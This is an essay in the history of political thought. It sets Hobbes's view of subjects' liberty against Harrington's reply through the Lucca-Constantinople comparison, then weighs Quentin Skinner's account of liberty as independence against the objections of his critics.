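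Hobbes had a possible reply to this argument. In chapter 28 of *Leviathan* he says that subjects did not give the sovereign the right to punish them. Before there was a government, everyone had a right to do whatever he thought necessary to preserve himself, and the sovereign kept his when the others laid theirs down. But this does not fit the case of Uriah, who according to chapter 21 gave David the right himself. If David had the right all along, he may not have needed Uriah's permission, but then it is hard to see why Uriah counts as the author of his own death.

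### What a subject may refuse

Hobbes left subjects some rights that they cannot promise away. People submit to a sovereign in order to stay alive, so a promise not to defend one's own life is void. Even a justly condemned man may refuse to kill or wound himself, fight those who come to kill him, and disobey an order to go without food or medicine. A suspect need not confess to a crime unless he is sure of a pardon. Submission by itself also does not oblige anyone to kill other people. Hobbes points out that saying "kill me, or my fellow, if you please" is different from saying "I will kill myself, or my fellow".

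Subjects may refuse dangerous or dishonourable orders unless refusing would defeat the purpose of having a sovereign. A timid man may send a good soldier to war in his place, but everyone must fight when the commonwealth needs them all. Nobody may defend another person against the sovereign's men, even if that person is innocent. However, rebels who all expect to hang may defend one another until the sovereign offers them a pardon.

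None of these rights puts the sovereign under any duty. A king may rightfully kill a man for refusing to fight, even though the man may rightfully refuse and then resist the executioner. Neither wrongs the other, but the king is likely to prevail because he has more soldiers.

Subjects also owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. This was a practical matter when *Leviathan* came out, because from January 1650 Parliament had required adult men to promise to be faithful to a commonwealth without a king or House of Lords, and many royalists doubted whether they could honestly do so. On Hobbes's account, a man whose life was in the new government's hands, and whom the defeated king could no longer protect, could submit with a clear conscience. Hobbes lets people judge for themselves whether a ruler is strong enough to protect them, since they will naturally obey whoever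 they see protecting them. By this test, they still owe obedience to a king who is strong but cruel.

### Why an absolute ruler might be mild

Because subjects have so few rights against the sovereign, most of their comfort depends on how he chooses to rule. In *De Cive*, Hobbes separates the right to supreme authority from its exercise, and elsewhere in the book he says that princes sometimes prudently refrain from using a right without losing any part of it. He saw no harm in a sovereign holding power he did not use.

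In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes advises rulers to leave people alone where they can. Laws, he says, should be like hedges, which are meant to keep travellers on the road, not to stop them. He thinks a law that the people do not need is a bad law even if the sovereign profits from it, and he calls such laws traps for money. But this is only advice, and a subject may not disobey a law just because it is unnecessary.

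Hobbes expected a sensible king to take the advice because, as he says in chapter 19, no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight a war. He had already written in the *Elements* that "the profit of the sovereign and subject goeth always together", and had used this to reject the old distinction between governing free men for their own good and ruling servants for their master's good. He thought there was only one kind of government, and that it benefited both sovereign and subject or neither.

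This gives a king a reason to look after his people as a whole, but it doesn't protect any individual subject. David's kingdom was no poorer for losing one soldier. Hobbes admits that a monarch may take everything a subject has to enrich a favourite, and replies only that an assembly has more favourites to enrich. Sidney's grazier, too, wants a healthy herd but still sends animals to slaughter. The argument also holds only while the king needs his subjects' money and military service.

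In *De Cive* Hobbes took up the fear that a ruler might kill innocent people out of anger or lust. He answered that such killings are a grievance only when they actually happen. Even a Nero, he thought, kills only people he knows, mainly those who have something he wants, so anyone who lives quietly is safe. Uriah, whose wife the king wanted, was such a victim. But Hobbes was recommending as a way to be safe what the neo-Roman writers had complained about, that people under an absolute ruler stop attempting anything that might attract his notice.

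### Who is to judge?

A neo-Roman writer would say that Hobbes's subjects have liberties without a remedy, because the sovereign is the judge in every case, including his own. Hobbes openly acknowledged this. A subject may sue the sovereign over a debt or land, before judges whom the sovereign appoints, if the sovereign's claim rests on an existing law. But if the sovereign takes something only by virtue of his power, no court can hear the case. Hobbes says that the subject authorised the taking, so he would be suing himself. The prisoner whom the judges of 1627 referred to the king's mercy was in much the same position.

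Subjects cannot protect themselves with a charter either. Hobbes holds that if a king keeps his crown but grants his people a liberty that would leave him unable to protect them, the grant is void, because the king cannot have understood what he was giving away. Hobbes lists levying money among the powers that a king cannot give away this way, so he would have agreed with Lord Finch about ship money. Wagner, in *Laws Living and Armed*, goes further and argues that Hobbes's subjects must keep the sovereign's power absolute even when the sovereign tries to legislate otherwise. On that reading, a king could not free his people from arbitrary power by limiting his own. He would have to give up the crown, and whoever took it would have the same power.

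Hobbes's defence is that someone must have final authority. If a court could overrule the king, the court would be the real sovereign, and everyone would depend on its will. If some other body could overrule the court, that body would be sovereign, and so on. He says that anyone who wants to limit the sovereign's power must submit to a greater power that can limit it. The kings of Sparta answered to magistrates called ephors, so he counted the ephors as the sovereign. By the same reasoning, the dukes of Venice were only officers, and the sovereign was whoever could send them to the marble gallows.

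He also argued that dividing the final power between several bodies would not help, because each part is useless without the others. Judges without soldiers cannot enforce their sentences, and a general without taxes cannot pay his army. If two bodies each hold some of these powers and then disagree, nobody can settle the dispute, so they fight. Hobbes thought the English civil war began this way, after most of the country came to believe that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers. He thought the worst that people in general could suffer under any government was hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of such a war.

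His first argument is hard to resist, and Parker had already granted that every state has an arbitrary power over itself. But the argument proves only that each question needs a final judge. One body might be the final judge of taxes and another of guilt, and neither would have the power that David had over Uriah. Hobbes's case against this arrangement rests on his second argument, which later history has not supported very well. Springborg observes that the mixed government Hobbes opposed eventually triumphed, in Britain as a constitutional monarchy. This example would not have impressed Hobbes, who wrote that even if people everywhere built their houses on sand, it would not follow that they ought to. He could also have said that Britain still has a sovereign, Parliament, and that no court can stop it from passing a law to put an innocent man to death.

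## Is a citizen of Lucca freer than a subject in Constantinople?

Hobbes thought people had no reason to feel freer under an assembly than under a king if the assembly could put an innocent man to death just as lawfully. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he compared Lucca, a small republic in Tuscany, with Constantinople, the capital of the Ottoman sultan, whom English writers commonly took as the model of an absolute ruler. Lucca had the word LIBERTAS on its turrets in large letters, but Hobbes wrote that nobody could infer from this that a man there had more liberty, or more "immunity from the service of the commonwealth", than a man in Constantinople. He concluded that "whether a commonwealth be monarchical, or popular, the freedom is still the same."

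Harrington replied in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), where he calls Hobbes "Leviathan". He accepted Hobbes's remark about immunity but rejected his conclusion.

### The word on the turrets

The service of the commonwealth meant paying taxes, fighting and obeying the law, and Lucca required these of its people just as the sultan did of his. Apart from the few orders that a subject may refuse, Hobbes held that a subject's liberty depends on "the silence of the law", meaning conduct on which the sovereign has made no rule. The extent of this liberty varies by place and time. Englishmen could once use force to retake land that someone else had wrongly occupied, until a statute forbade it. Hobbes also noted that in some countries a man may have many wives. He did not name them, but polygamy was legal in Constantinople, so a Turk there had at least one liberty that a man in Lucca lacked.

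Hobbes meant, then, that we cannot tell how much liberty people have from whether one man or an assembly rules them, because either can make any number of laws. He cannot have meant that people everywhere have the same amount.

Hobbes explained the word on Lucca's turrets as a claim about the city. An independent state may do whatever it judges best for itself, as each person could without government. The Athenians and Romans were free in this sense because their rulers could resist or invade other peoples, though no Athenian was at liberty to resist Athens. Hobbes did not think this liberty was much to boast about. In *De Cive*, he had called the liberty of people outside any state "most entire, but unfruitfull", and in *Leviathan* he says that independent states live in perpetual war, with cannons pointed at their neighbours. Lucca had finished its last and most expensive ring of walls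 in 1645, according to the city's tourist office, Turismo Lucca.

Santi (2017), in *I Turchi di Omero?*, argues that Hobbes chose the two cities because they were as unlike as possible. Constantinople ruled a vast, expanding empire, while Lucca was small, fragile and surrounded by the Grand Duke of Tuscany's lands. If subjects are equally free in these two places, the form of government presumably makes no difference to their freedom anywhere. Santi suggests that Hobbes could have read about both cities in English translations of Giovanni Botero, an Italian writer on the world's cities and kingdoms.

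Historians of Lucca agree with Hobbes about what *libertas* meant there. Sabbatini, who has studied the republic's diplomacy, says the motto on the city gates referred to the independence of the state. Giuli, in *L'oblio come strumento di sopravvivenza politica*, adds that the word had once also suggested open debate among citizens, but gradually lost that meaning as a few families took over the government.

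### Hobbes's quarrel with Greek and Roman books

Hobbes thought people confused the city's liberty with their own because of what they had read. According to him, the Athenians were taught that they were free and that everyone under a monarchy was a slave, so that they would not want a different government. Aristotle put this into his *Politics*. The Romans learned to hate monarchy from the men who had deposed their king and divided his power among themselves, and Cicero based his political theory on Roman opinion. Boys in Hobbes's day read these authors at school and grew up approving of riots and of trying to control their sovereigns. He wrote that "there was never anything so dearly bought" as the learning of Greek and Latin, because so much blood had followed from it.

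Hobbes gives a possible explanation of why Athenians believed they were free, but it does not show that they were wrong, because a government can have selfish reasons for teaching something true. His objection to Aristotle's and Cicero's method is stronger. He says they copied the rights of commonwealths from the practice of their own, as grammarians take the rules of a language from the way people happen to speak it, rather than deriving those rights from nature.

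Harrington answered that one might as well tell the physician William Harvey that he had copied his discovery of the circulation of the blood from "the anatomy of this or that body" and not from nature. Hammersley explains in *The Inspiration Behind Oceana 3* that Harrington thought of politics as a kind of anatomy. He compared actual states, past and present, to find out what held them together, whereas Hobbes reasoned from definitions. This is a good defence of learning from Athens and Rome, but the method depends on describing each state correctly, and Harrington described Lucca poorly.

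### Liberty from the laws and by the laws

Harrington began with the distinction between the city's liberty and the citizen's. He said that Hobbes might as well claim that the estates of private men are the riches of the commonwealth and not of the men who own them. A country can be rich because its people are rich, and Harrington thought it could also be free because its people are free.

Harrington accused Hobbes of "a little equivocation" between liberty *from* the laws and liberty *by* the laws, meaning the liberty that the laws secure. He agreed that a man in Lucca has no more liberty from the laws of Lucca than a Turk has from those of Constantinople, since both must obey, and said that this was true of all governments. But he thought that hardly any two governments gave the same liberty by their laws. The greatest bashaw, one of the sultan's high officials, is a tenant "as well of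 his head as of his estate", and keeps both only as long as his lord pleases. The poorest man in Lucca who has land owns both outright, and only the law can control him. Harrington added that every private man had a hand in making that law, in order to protect every private man's liberty.

Hobbes could have agreed that laws protect people. In the same chapter he says that they cannot do so without a sword in somebody's hand to enforce them, and he valued the sovereign largely for providing that sword. But he would have called this protection peace or safety rather than liberty. The sultan's laws also protected shopkeepers from thieves. Harrington meant protection from the ruler himself, which Hobbes thought no subject could have under any government.

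### Two olive growers

Suppose two men each have forty olive trees. For thirty years they pay the same tax, obey the same rules and sell their oil where they like, and nobody troubles either of them. One holds his trees by a grant that the sultan may withdraw for any reason. The other holds his under a law like the one Harrington imagined in Lucca. If an official tries to seize his trees, this second man can go to a court that must apply the law, and if somebody proposes to repeal the law, he can vote against it.

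For Hobbes, the two men are equally free throughout the thirty years, because nothing stops either of them from doing what the other may do. The citizen of Lucca has a small share in governing, and he may worry less, but Hobbes would not count either advantage as liberty. If the sultan takes the trees in the thirty-first year, the subject in Constantinople becomes less free then.

Harrington would say that the subject in Constantinople was never free, because he kept his grove only as long as the sultan did not change his mind. If a courtier wants the grove, the subject can only beg the sultan to refuse, while a citizen of Lucca can insist that the courtier take his claim to court.

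Suppose that Lucca forbids its growers to sell oil abroad, and the sultan does not. Hobbes would have to say that the grower in Lucca has become less free than the one in Constantinople. Harrington would still call the Luccan freer, since he had a say in the law and can vote to change it.

### Land and power

The second man's law is useless if nobody can enforce it against the government. Hobbes had written that agreements are only "words and breath" without the public sword. Harrington thought this was true in Turkey, but he asked who held that sword and who fed the man holding it. An army, he wrote, is "a beast that has a great belly", so whoever owns the land that feeds it will control it.

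From this Harrington worked out what kind of government a country would have. If one man owns all the land, or about three-quarters of it, he can feed an army that obeys only him, and he will be an absolute monarch. He believed that in Turkey only the sultan could lawfully own land. Horsemen held it from him in return for fighting, so the sultan could dismiss any claim that he ruled by agreement. If nobles own most of the land and feed the soldiers, a king has to keep his promises to them. If the land is spread so widely that no one man or small group outweighs the rest, the country will be a commonwealth, unless someone imposes another government by force.

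Harrington wrote that "equality of estates causes equality of power", and that equality of power is the liberty of every man. He wanted no small group to own enough land to make the others depend on them, but he did not require everyone to own the same acreage. To prevent such concentration, he wanted an "agrarian", a law fixing how land was distributed.

Harrington's account also explains why a charter from the sultan would not free the first olive grower. The sultan would still own the land and feed the army, and could revoke the charter whenever he liked.

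But Harrington also wrote that anyone who lacks bread is the servant of whoever will feed him. So a labourer who picks olives for wages is the grower's servant, even if the growers are each other's equals. Harrington compared a bashaw with the poorest man in Lucca "that has land", and he did not say how free the man without land was.

### Is the citizen a tenant too?

Hammersley notes that Hobbes never responded to Harrington directly and does not seem to have engaged with his ideas, so his best reply has to be reconstructed from *Leviathan*. That reply would be that the citizen of Lucca is a tenant too. The law protects his trees, but the assembly that made the law can repeal it. He has one vote, and if the others outvote him he loses his trees, just as Aristides had to leave Athens when his fellow citizens banished him. On this view, the two olive growers differ only in the number of their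 landlords, which is one in Constantinople and several hundred in Lucca.

Since the people who make the laws "are but men", Harrington wrote, the main question is how a commonwealth can be an empire of laws and not of men. He did not expect lawmakers to be unselfish, so he took his answer from two girls who have to share a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the first girl cuts evenly to avoid getting the smaller piece.

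Harrington applied this to a group of twenty men. He thought that about six would prove wiser than the rest and should form a senate, which debates and proposes laws but cannot pass them. The other fourteen accept or reject what the senate proposes. If the six could also choose, they could keep the whole cake. He said that a single council that both proposes and decides will split into factions, because its members can only scramble for the cake among themselves. A whole nation has too many people to meet, so an assembly of representatives has to choose for them.

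Hobbes had mocked the idea that laws govern people, since even a man who cannot read knows that he obeys those who can hurt him and not pieces of paper. Harrington replied that, by this reasoning, an army facing artillery is afraid of one gunner, since a cannon is only cold iron until somebody fires it. He granted that a law needs a magistrate as a cannon needs a gunner, but argued that the magistrate must answer to the people for following the law, so that the sword that enforces the law is "in it and not above it".

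The law later failed to protect Harrington because the officers who should have carried it out served the king and did not answer to the people. The introduction to the Project Gutenberg text of Harrington's *Oceana* recounts how Charles II's government arrested him in December 1661 without telling him why. He asked his questioners whether Alexander the Great had hanged Aristotle for writing under his rule, and said he trusted that the king would behave as the greatest princes had. The government held him for five months without trial. When he obtained a writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to bring a prisoner before a court, his jailers moved him by night to an island off Plymouth.

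Harrington's cake example is a less convincing answer to Hobbes. Dividing and choosing works because there are only two girls and both want the larger piece. In a group of twenty, the six who propose could suggest sharing out the land of one unpopular neighbour, and the others could agree. Harrington said a well-designed assembly could never have any interest except that of the whole people, but this assumes the people have a single interest. Parker had made the same assumption when he trusted Parliament.

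The sultan risks little by taking one man's trees, but landowners in such an assembly who vote to take a neighbour's trees without cause make their own less secure. This gives them a reason to leave each other's property alone, but does not guarantee that they will. Harrington therefore has a good argument from risk, but by the argument from status, the olive grower must not depend on his neighbours' will either if he is to be free.

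### How Lucca was governed

The real Lucca was much less free than Harrington supposed. Tirelli, Romiti and Tori, in *Archivio di Stato di Lucca*, describe how a popular republic became an oligarchy. In 1369 the emperor Charles IV freed the city from Pisan rule, and it set up a popular government. A law of 1556 restricted public office to citizens with certain qualifications, and in 1628 the republic created a Golden Book of ruling families. Turismo Lucca puts their number at 224. Ten Elders headed the government for two months at a time, and Turismo Lucca's *RI-Conoscere le Mura* says they had to stay locked in the palace until their term ended.

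So when Harrington wrote, it was not true that every private man in Lucca helped make the law. He defended Venice, where about 3,000 men governed, by claiming that the republic had originally included everyone and that the people now outside it had either chosen to stay out or been conquered. Even if that was true of Venice, Lucca had excluded people by law. Lucca also failed Harrington's test of the cake, since those who cut and those who chose came from the same families.

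Lucca also had a form of the ostracism that Hobbes described in Athens. Giuli reports that from 1482 the General Council could banish a person for up to three years if three-quarters of its members agreed in an anonymous ballot. The council introduced this power to control insolent young men. A committee of three nobles, which had existed since 1371, served as secret service and political police. In 1750, a century after *Leviathan*, it arrested Giovanni Antonio Maria Cipriani, a country priest who had written to officials in neighbouring Tuscany about roadworks on the border. He was tortured without a formal trial and secretly strangled in prison.

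Hobbes's rejoinder is strong against this picture of Lucca, because a small landowner there depended on a few hundred nobles whom he could not vote out. He was probably still safer than a bashaw, since it is harder to provoke three-quarters of a council than one sultan. But this only made him less likely to suffer, whereas Harrington had said that nothing but the law could control him.

Hobbes took the word on Lucca's turrets to mean that the city was independent, but it was formally subject to the Holy Roman Emperor. Giuli explains that each emperor personally granted its privileges as a "free imperial city", so Lucca sent two ambassadors to every new emperor to ask him to confirm them. Livy's English translator would not have called this "true libertie", which depends on nobody else's will and pleasure. When Lucca's government learned that Gregorio Leti, a Milanese writer, was about to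 describe the city as a fief of the empire in a biography of Charles V published in 1700, it sent him corrections and a large sum of money. Leti took out the word "fief" and wrote that Lucca enjoyed all the conditions of an absolutely free government.

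## How did historians recover the dispute, and is their account sound?

Harrington's reasoning implies that a man who held his olive trees at the sultan's pleasure was unfree even in the years when nobody touched them. Three centuries later, the best-known account of liberty in English, Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, left out this kind of unfreedom. Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, gave it as his inaugural lecture in 1958. He defined negative liberty as the absence of interference or coercion. Positive liberty is harder to define. Alexander, in *Skinner and Liberty*, complains that it ranged from a system of ruling and being ruled, to a paradoxical condition in which people become free by being slaves, to a religion or a totalitarian state.

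Unused power makes no difference to negative or positive liberty. The sultan has not interfered with the grower, so the grower has his full negative liberty. A believer in positive liberty might object that the grower has no share in governing Constantinople, or that he cannot govern his own appetites, but neither objection is about what the sultan could do to his trees. Skinner called his 2001 lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty* because he thought Berlin had left one out. This third concept requires the absence of dependence on someone else's will, whereas negative liberty requires only the absence of interference.

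### Four decades of work

Skinner reached the subject through Hobbes. Collins (2009), in *Quentin Skinner's Hobbes and the Neo-Republican Project*, writes that when Skinner began, Hobbes was "still the plaything of philosophers and political scientists", nearly all of whom ignored his historical setting. Skinner's articles of 1965 and 1966 put Hobbes back among the political writers of the English revolution. Howard Warrender accused Skinner of reducing the classics of political philosophy to "tracts for the times".

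Skinner turned to liberty in essays of 1984, 1985 and 1990. At the time he thought that republicans such as Machiavelli had wanted ordinary negative liberty, and had valued public service as the way to keep it. In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in November 1997, which became the book *Liberty before Liberalism*, he made the stronger claim that some seventeenth-century English writers had meant something different by "liberty".

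The philosopher Philip Pettit had helped to change Skinner's mind. Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which drew on Skinner's essays, defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as exposure to someone else's uncontrolled power to interfere. Skinner acknowledged a debt to the book. But he rejects Pettit's version of the idea as unhistorical, according to the historian David Wootton, who reviewed Skinner's latest book for Engelsberg Ideas.

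Skinner then extended the story in two books. *Hobbes and Republican Liberty* (2008) traces how Hobbes changed his mind between 1640 and 1651. *Liberty as Independence* (2025) traces his opponents' idea of liberty from the Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, to the 1830s. Le Mauff (2026), in *Libres, au risque de l’arbitraire ?*, summarizes the later book's thesis as a fundamental change in liberal thought, from liberty as independence from power to liberty as the mere absence of hindrances.

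### Texts as moves in an argument

Skinner's method starts from the principle that words are deeds. If a dinner guest remarks that it is getting late, someone who knows only what the words mean will miss that he is asking to go home. Skinner treats political books the same way. To understand a definition in Hobbes, we have to know what he was doing when he offered it, which requires knowing whom he was answering and what they had said.

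Peter Laslett's edition of Locke's *Two Treatises* had already shown how much this could matter. Laslett showed that Locke wrote the second treatise several years before the Revolution of 1688, as a dangerous attack on Charles II's attempt to rule absolutely. Readers had previously taken it for a celebration of the Revolution.

The method also gave historians a reason to take political ideas seriously. In the mid-twentieth century, according to The New York Review of Books, Marxists often dismissed ideas as reflections of material forces, and followers of the historian Sir Lewis Namier dismissed the principles of eighteenth-century politicians as "cant". Skinner could reply that even a cynical politician must use arguments his audience will accept, so those arguments affect what he can get away with.

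In *Liberty before Liberalism*, Skinner said that historians owe it to their consciences to ask what practical use their work has, and answered that they can recover lost ideas and so offer alternatives to current ones. Worden saw a conflict here, because an idea that belongs to the quarrels of 1649 is hard to apply today, and anyone who strips those quarrels away is doing what the unhistorical philosophers did. He also suspected that Skinner's interest in the present had affected what Skinner found in the past.

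The political theorist Ellen Meiksins Wood, who reviewed the 2008 book in the London Review of Books, complained that Skinner's contexts consist entirely of other people's words. His two-volume history of political thought from 1300 to 1600 contains little or nothing about peasants, landholding, trade or social protest.

These doubts about Skinner's method matter only if the method led him to get the history wrong. He makes four historical claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that English writers of the mid-seventeenth century shared a coherent theory of liberty as independence. The second is that Hobbes revised his definition of liberty to defeat that theory. The third is that the theory nevertheless prevailed in Britain for most of the eighteenth century, and the fourth is that its opponents displaced it after 1776 because it was too radical.

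### Was there a neo-Roman theory?

Worden agrees that the republic's defenders were ready to equate liberty with the people's control over lawmaking, and he credits Skinner with noticing this when earlier scholars had not. But he thinks readers would find the idea at the centre of their books only if they were looking for it there. The same writers also wanted military glory, public offices open to men well outside the nobility, and proud citizens. He doubts that all these hopes came from a single principle of independence.

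Worden also doubts that Skinner's writers took from Rome the principle that dependence on a ruler's will is incompatible with liberty. None of them acknowledges a Roman source. English authors had held the principle since Tudor times, if not earlier, and Parker and the Levellers had called such dependence slavery before the republic existed. Worden thinks Skinner has reversed cause and effect. In his view, the writers of 1649 picked up whatever ideas of liberty would help them justify the king's execution, rather than turning against monarchy because of a theory of liberty.

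Most of this evidence supports Skinner on the main point. If Tudor authors, Parker and the Levellers all used the argument, it was more common than he first claimed. The need to justify the king's execution also cannot explain why Parker used it in 1640, when he wanted to keep the king. But Worden's evidence does count against the idea that a distinct school formed around 1650.

Skinner has since moved in this direction. His later work traces the idea through Bracton, and his 2025 book adds the judge Sir John Fortescue in the 1460s and Sir Thomas Smith in the 1580s. This lineage helps explain why the writers of the 1650s did not mention a debt to Roman law, since much of it had reached them as English law. Skinner has also dropped the label "neo-Roman", which had made these writers sound like a school.

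Springborg disputes Skinner's reading of his Roman source. In the passage he quotes from the *Digest*, slaves are in their masters' power, and the Latin contains no reference to arbitrary will. Like Arena, she takes *arbitrium* to mean a judge's or arbitrator's decision. She concludes that Roman liberty was compatible with having a master who was himself subject to law, and therefore with a constitutional monarchy. But Parker and Sidney objected to a ruler whom the law did not bind, so her reading of the Latin does not undermine their argument.

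Wood asks whether people who agreed that dependence is slavery agreed about anything else. Parker traced the king's power to the people, but he thought they could not take their power back from a parliament once they had set it up. The Levellers held that consent must be continuous and must come from individuals with rights they cannot give away. In the army's debates at Putney in 1647, the radical Thomas Rainsborough claimed that "the poorest he that is in England" had the same rights as the greatest. Cromwell later arrested Leveller leaders and crushed their supporters in the army. Gerrard Winstanley went further than any of them, saying that nobody could be independent under any government while there was private property.

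Wood thinks that Parker may have been as far from the Levellers as he was from Hobbes, and she is probably right about their practical aims. But Parker and the Levellers all objected to living at another's will, though they disagreed about whether the danger was the king's will, Parliament's or the landlord's. Skinner has shown that they shared this premise. Calling it a theory overstates it, because the premise alone did not settle who should vote or own land.

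### Did Hobbes change his definition to defeat it?

Hobbes certainly changed what he wrote. In *De Cive* he recognised two kinds of impediment to motion. Some are external, like the hedges and walls that keep a traveller from trampling the crops beside the road. He called the others *arbitraria*, because they work through our own choice. A man on a ship, for example, could throw himself into the sea if he were able to will it. The political philosopher Lena Halldenius, reviewing Skinner's 2008 book, gives the more politically important example of a subject so afraid of punishment that he cannot will to disobey.

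In *Leviathan* Hobbes kept only external impediments as limits on liberty. He now said that liberty in the proper sense is "corporal liberty", meaning freedom from chains and prison, and that it was absurd for men to clamour for something "they so manifestly enjoy".

Dropping internal impediments from his definition of liberty helped Hobbes against the neo-Roman writers, whatever his reason for doing it. If fear can be an impediment, a courtier who keeps quiet because of what the king might do to him has lost some of his liberty, even though the king has done nothing. After the change, Hobbes no longer had to admit this.

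Hobbes's reason is harder to establish. Skinner says that Hobbes was answering the defenders of free states, but Hobbes also had a reason unrelated to them. He held that people who act from fear still act voluntarily, so it was awkward for him to count fear as an obstacle to liberty. He might have noticed this problem even if nobody in England had defended free states, and Skinner himself says that *Leviathan* removed it.

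Several scholars doubt that Hobbes changed much. Springborg says that he "never moves far from his original positions", and that the different occasions on which he wrote may explain the differences of emphasis. Collins notes that Pettit also denies any dramatic development. Collins adds that Hobbes debated free will at length with John Bramhall, a bishop, in 1645, yet left the passage about *arbitraria* alone when he enlarged *De Cive* in 1647. Collins takes this as a sign that Skinner makes too much of the passage. This evidence is not decisive, since Hobbes began *Leviathan* later and may have changed his mind by then.

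Wood accepts that Hobbes's definition of liberty changed, but thinks he was at least as worried about crowds as about republicans. In December 1640 fifteen thousand people signed a petition to abolish bishops, and hundreds of them carried it to the House of Commons. A year later Parliament issued the Grand Remonstrance, a list of more than two hundred complaints against the king, and aimed it at the public. Sir Edward Dering, who had supported the popular side, was appalled that members should "remonstrate downward, tell stories to the people". Hobbes wrote in *De Cive* that when rebels take up arms it is wrong to say the people have done so, because the people can act together only through their sovereign.

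Collins thinks that Hobbes's main target was the clergy. Skinner cites two passages from *Behemoth*, Hobbes's history of the civil war, that blame readers of ancient books for preferring democracy. But Hobbes wrote the whole of *Behemoth* as an attack on churchmen who had usurped power.

Even so, the defenders of free states were plainly among Hobbes's targets. He attacks Greek and Roman books and remarks on Lucca in the same chapter of *Leviathan* that contains his new definition of liberty. He was probably glad that this definition embarrassed the defenders, but it is much less certain that he revised it for that purpose.

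Hobbes's new definition of liberty also did less against the neo-Roman writers than Skinner suggests. Laws do not physically restrain anyone, so subjects have the corporal liberty to break them. Yet in an earlier chapter, where he also defines liberty as the absence of external impediments, Hobbes says that a person cannot be both obliged and free in the same matter. Skinner explains that Hobbes treats people both as bodies, which lose liberty only through physical obstacles, and as subjects, who are bound by the "artificial chains" of the law. Halldenius admires this explanation but thinks that Hobbes then needed a second definition, for the liberty of subjects. Hobbes's comparison of Lucca with Constantinople, his most direct answer to the defenders of free states, is about the liberty of subjects. It therefore relies on the silence of the law rather than on his new account of chains and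 prisons.

### Did the theory prevail in eighteenth-century Britain?

Hobbes's view of liberty did not prevail at once. On Skinner's account, most people in England between 1688 and the American Revolution thought of liberty as independence. The Whigs, the party that defended the Revolution of 1688, said it had made the English free because they no longer depended on the king's will. More radical Whigs accepted this definition of liberty but denied that England met it. They pointed to the standing army and the public debt, and other writers pointed to wives, servants and slaves. Alexander also mentions the novelists Fielding, Richardson and Smollett, whom Skinner reads as exposing the lies behind official talk of English freedom. The American colonists then used the same idea of liberty against Parliament when it taxed them without representation.

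Skinner supports this with hundreds of sermons, pamphlets and treatises. Alexander reports that the historian Colin Kidd, after decades of reading in the period, found authors in the book he had never heard of. But however many sources Skinner quotes, they show only that many people held a view. To show that it prevailed, he would also have to say how many people held other views. Wootton accuses him of stating a pattern and then piling up examples that fit it.

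Wootton looked for examples that do not fit Skinner's account, and discusses about a dozen British texts that Skinner left out. Thomas Rutherforth's lectures on natural law, published between 1754 and 1756, are the most interesting. Rutherforth, who became Regius Professor of Divinity at Cambridge in 1756, defined liberty as the absence of constraint, as Hobbes had. He thought individuals could be free under an absolute monarch who ruled by law for the common good, but could be confident of staying free only where the nation governed itself through representatives. He therefore combined Hobbes's definition with the constitution the neo-Roman writers supported, and connected the two with the argument from risk.

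Other authors put liberty halfway between slavery and anarchy. John Hervey, an important courtier, wrote in 1734 that the best government saves people both from "absolute submission to the will of another" and from the confusion of following only their own. Yet Skinner counts him as a straightforward believer in independence. Even Locke may not fit Skinner's account. Wootton cites Robin Douglass, another reviewer, for the point that Locke uses the term independence only for people or states with no common government, not for the liberty of citizens.

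Wootton also finds it astonishing that Skinner ignores the century's long argument about religious toleration. In 1720 Benjamin Ibbot, a royal chaplain, preached that people hand over their persons and property to the magistrate but keep their freedom of conscience. Someone who believes this wants protection against every government, including one he helped elect. Skinner's inattention to religion also shows in small things. He puzzles over why English writers kept saying that they sat under their vines and fig trees when they had neither, although the phrase comes from the Bible.

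Wootton calls his own search a "random rummage", and his dozen texts cannot show what most people thought any better than Skinner's hundreds can. But several of the writers he cites were prominent, and they saw no need to choose between the two conceptions of liberty. Worden had suggested as much in his review of *Liberty before Liberalism*, saying that by the eighteenth century the two "mingled freely". Skinner's quotations show that people constantly talked about liberty as the opposite of slavery, but not that most of them would have called the subjects of a gentle absolute king unfree.

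### Was it too radical to survive?

In 1776 Richard Price defended the American colonists in *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty*. Alexander lists nine writers whom Skinner shows attacking the book, including Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, and the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson. More attacks followed after the French Revolution. In 1832 the legal philosopher John Austin wrote that "liberty can mean nothing else but exemption from restraint". Later liberals such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took this view for granted, and Berlin inherited it from them.

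Skinner argues that the older idea of liberty died because it was too egalitarian, whereas historians, as Laborde explains, had often supposed that it was too elitist for a commercial age. If dependence is slavery, then colonies, wives, servants, slaves and everyone without a vote all have a grievance. A definition on which people are free wherever the law leaves them alone requires much less. The theologian William Paley complained that the older definitions would "inflame expectations that can never be gratified".

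Paley's remark is good evidence that some critics feared the consequences of the idea. The timing of the replies to Price also supports Skinner's explanation, since controversy over America plainly provoked them. But three other explanations compete with his.

Wootton argues that the supposedly new view was old. Benjamin Hoadly, later a bishop, wrote in 1706 that government exists to make people happy, and that the most arbitrary prince has no more right to make his subjects miserable than the most limited one. This is close to what Bentham's generation said seventy years later. Skinner can answer that an old argument may become popular for a new reason, and he does trace the view back to Hobbes. Hoadly's book is therefore a problem only for the suggestion that Price's critics had to find a new purpose for government.

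Writing in the 1990s, Worden doubted that the two sides ever fought. Most of the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century authors whom Skinner quotes complain about confused talk of liberty without saying whose, and Worden guessed that they were not thinking of Milton or Harrington. They may have wanted only to separate two ideas that everyone had been using together. Price's opponents did name him, so their replies partly answer Worden's doubt.

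Alexander blames the Whigs for the decline of liberty as independence. They had attached the idea to a government full of patronage and privilege, so people came to see it as hypocrisy and preferred a less ambitious definition of liberty. He also thinks the idea was too demanding for any state to satisfy. On this explanation, many people rejected it because they no longer believed in it, not because it threatened them.

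Probably all of these things happened to some extent, and Skinner's evidence does not show which mattered most. His explanation appeals to him partly because he regrets the change of definition. According to Laborde, he thinks it closed off reforms in Britain that Price, Thomas Paine and Mary Wollstonecraft had at least been able to imagine.

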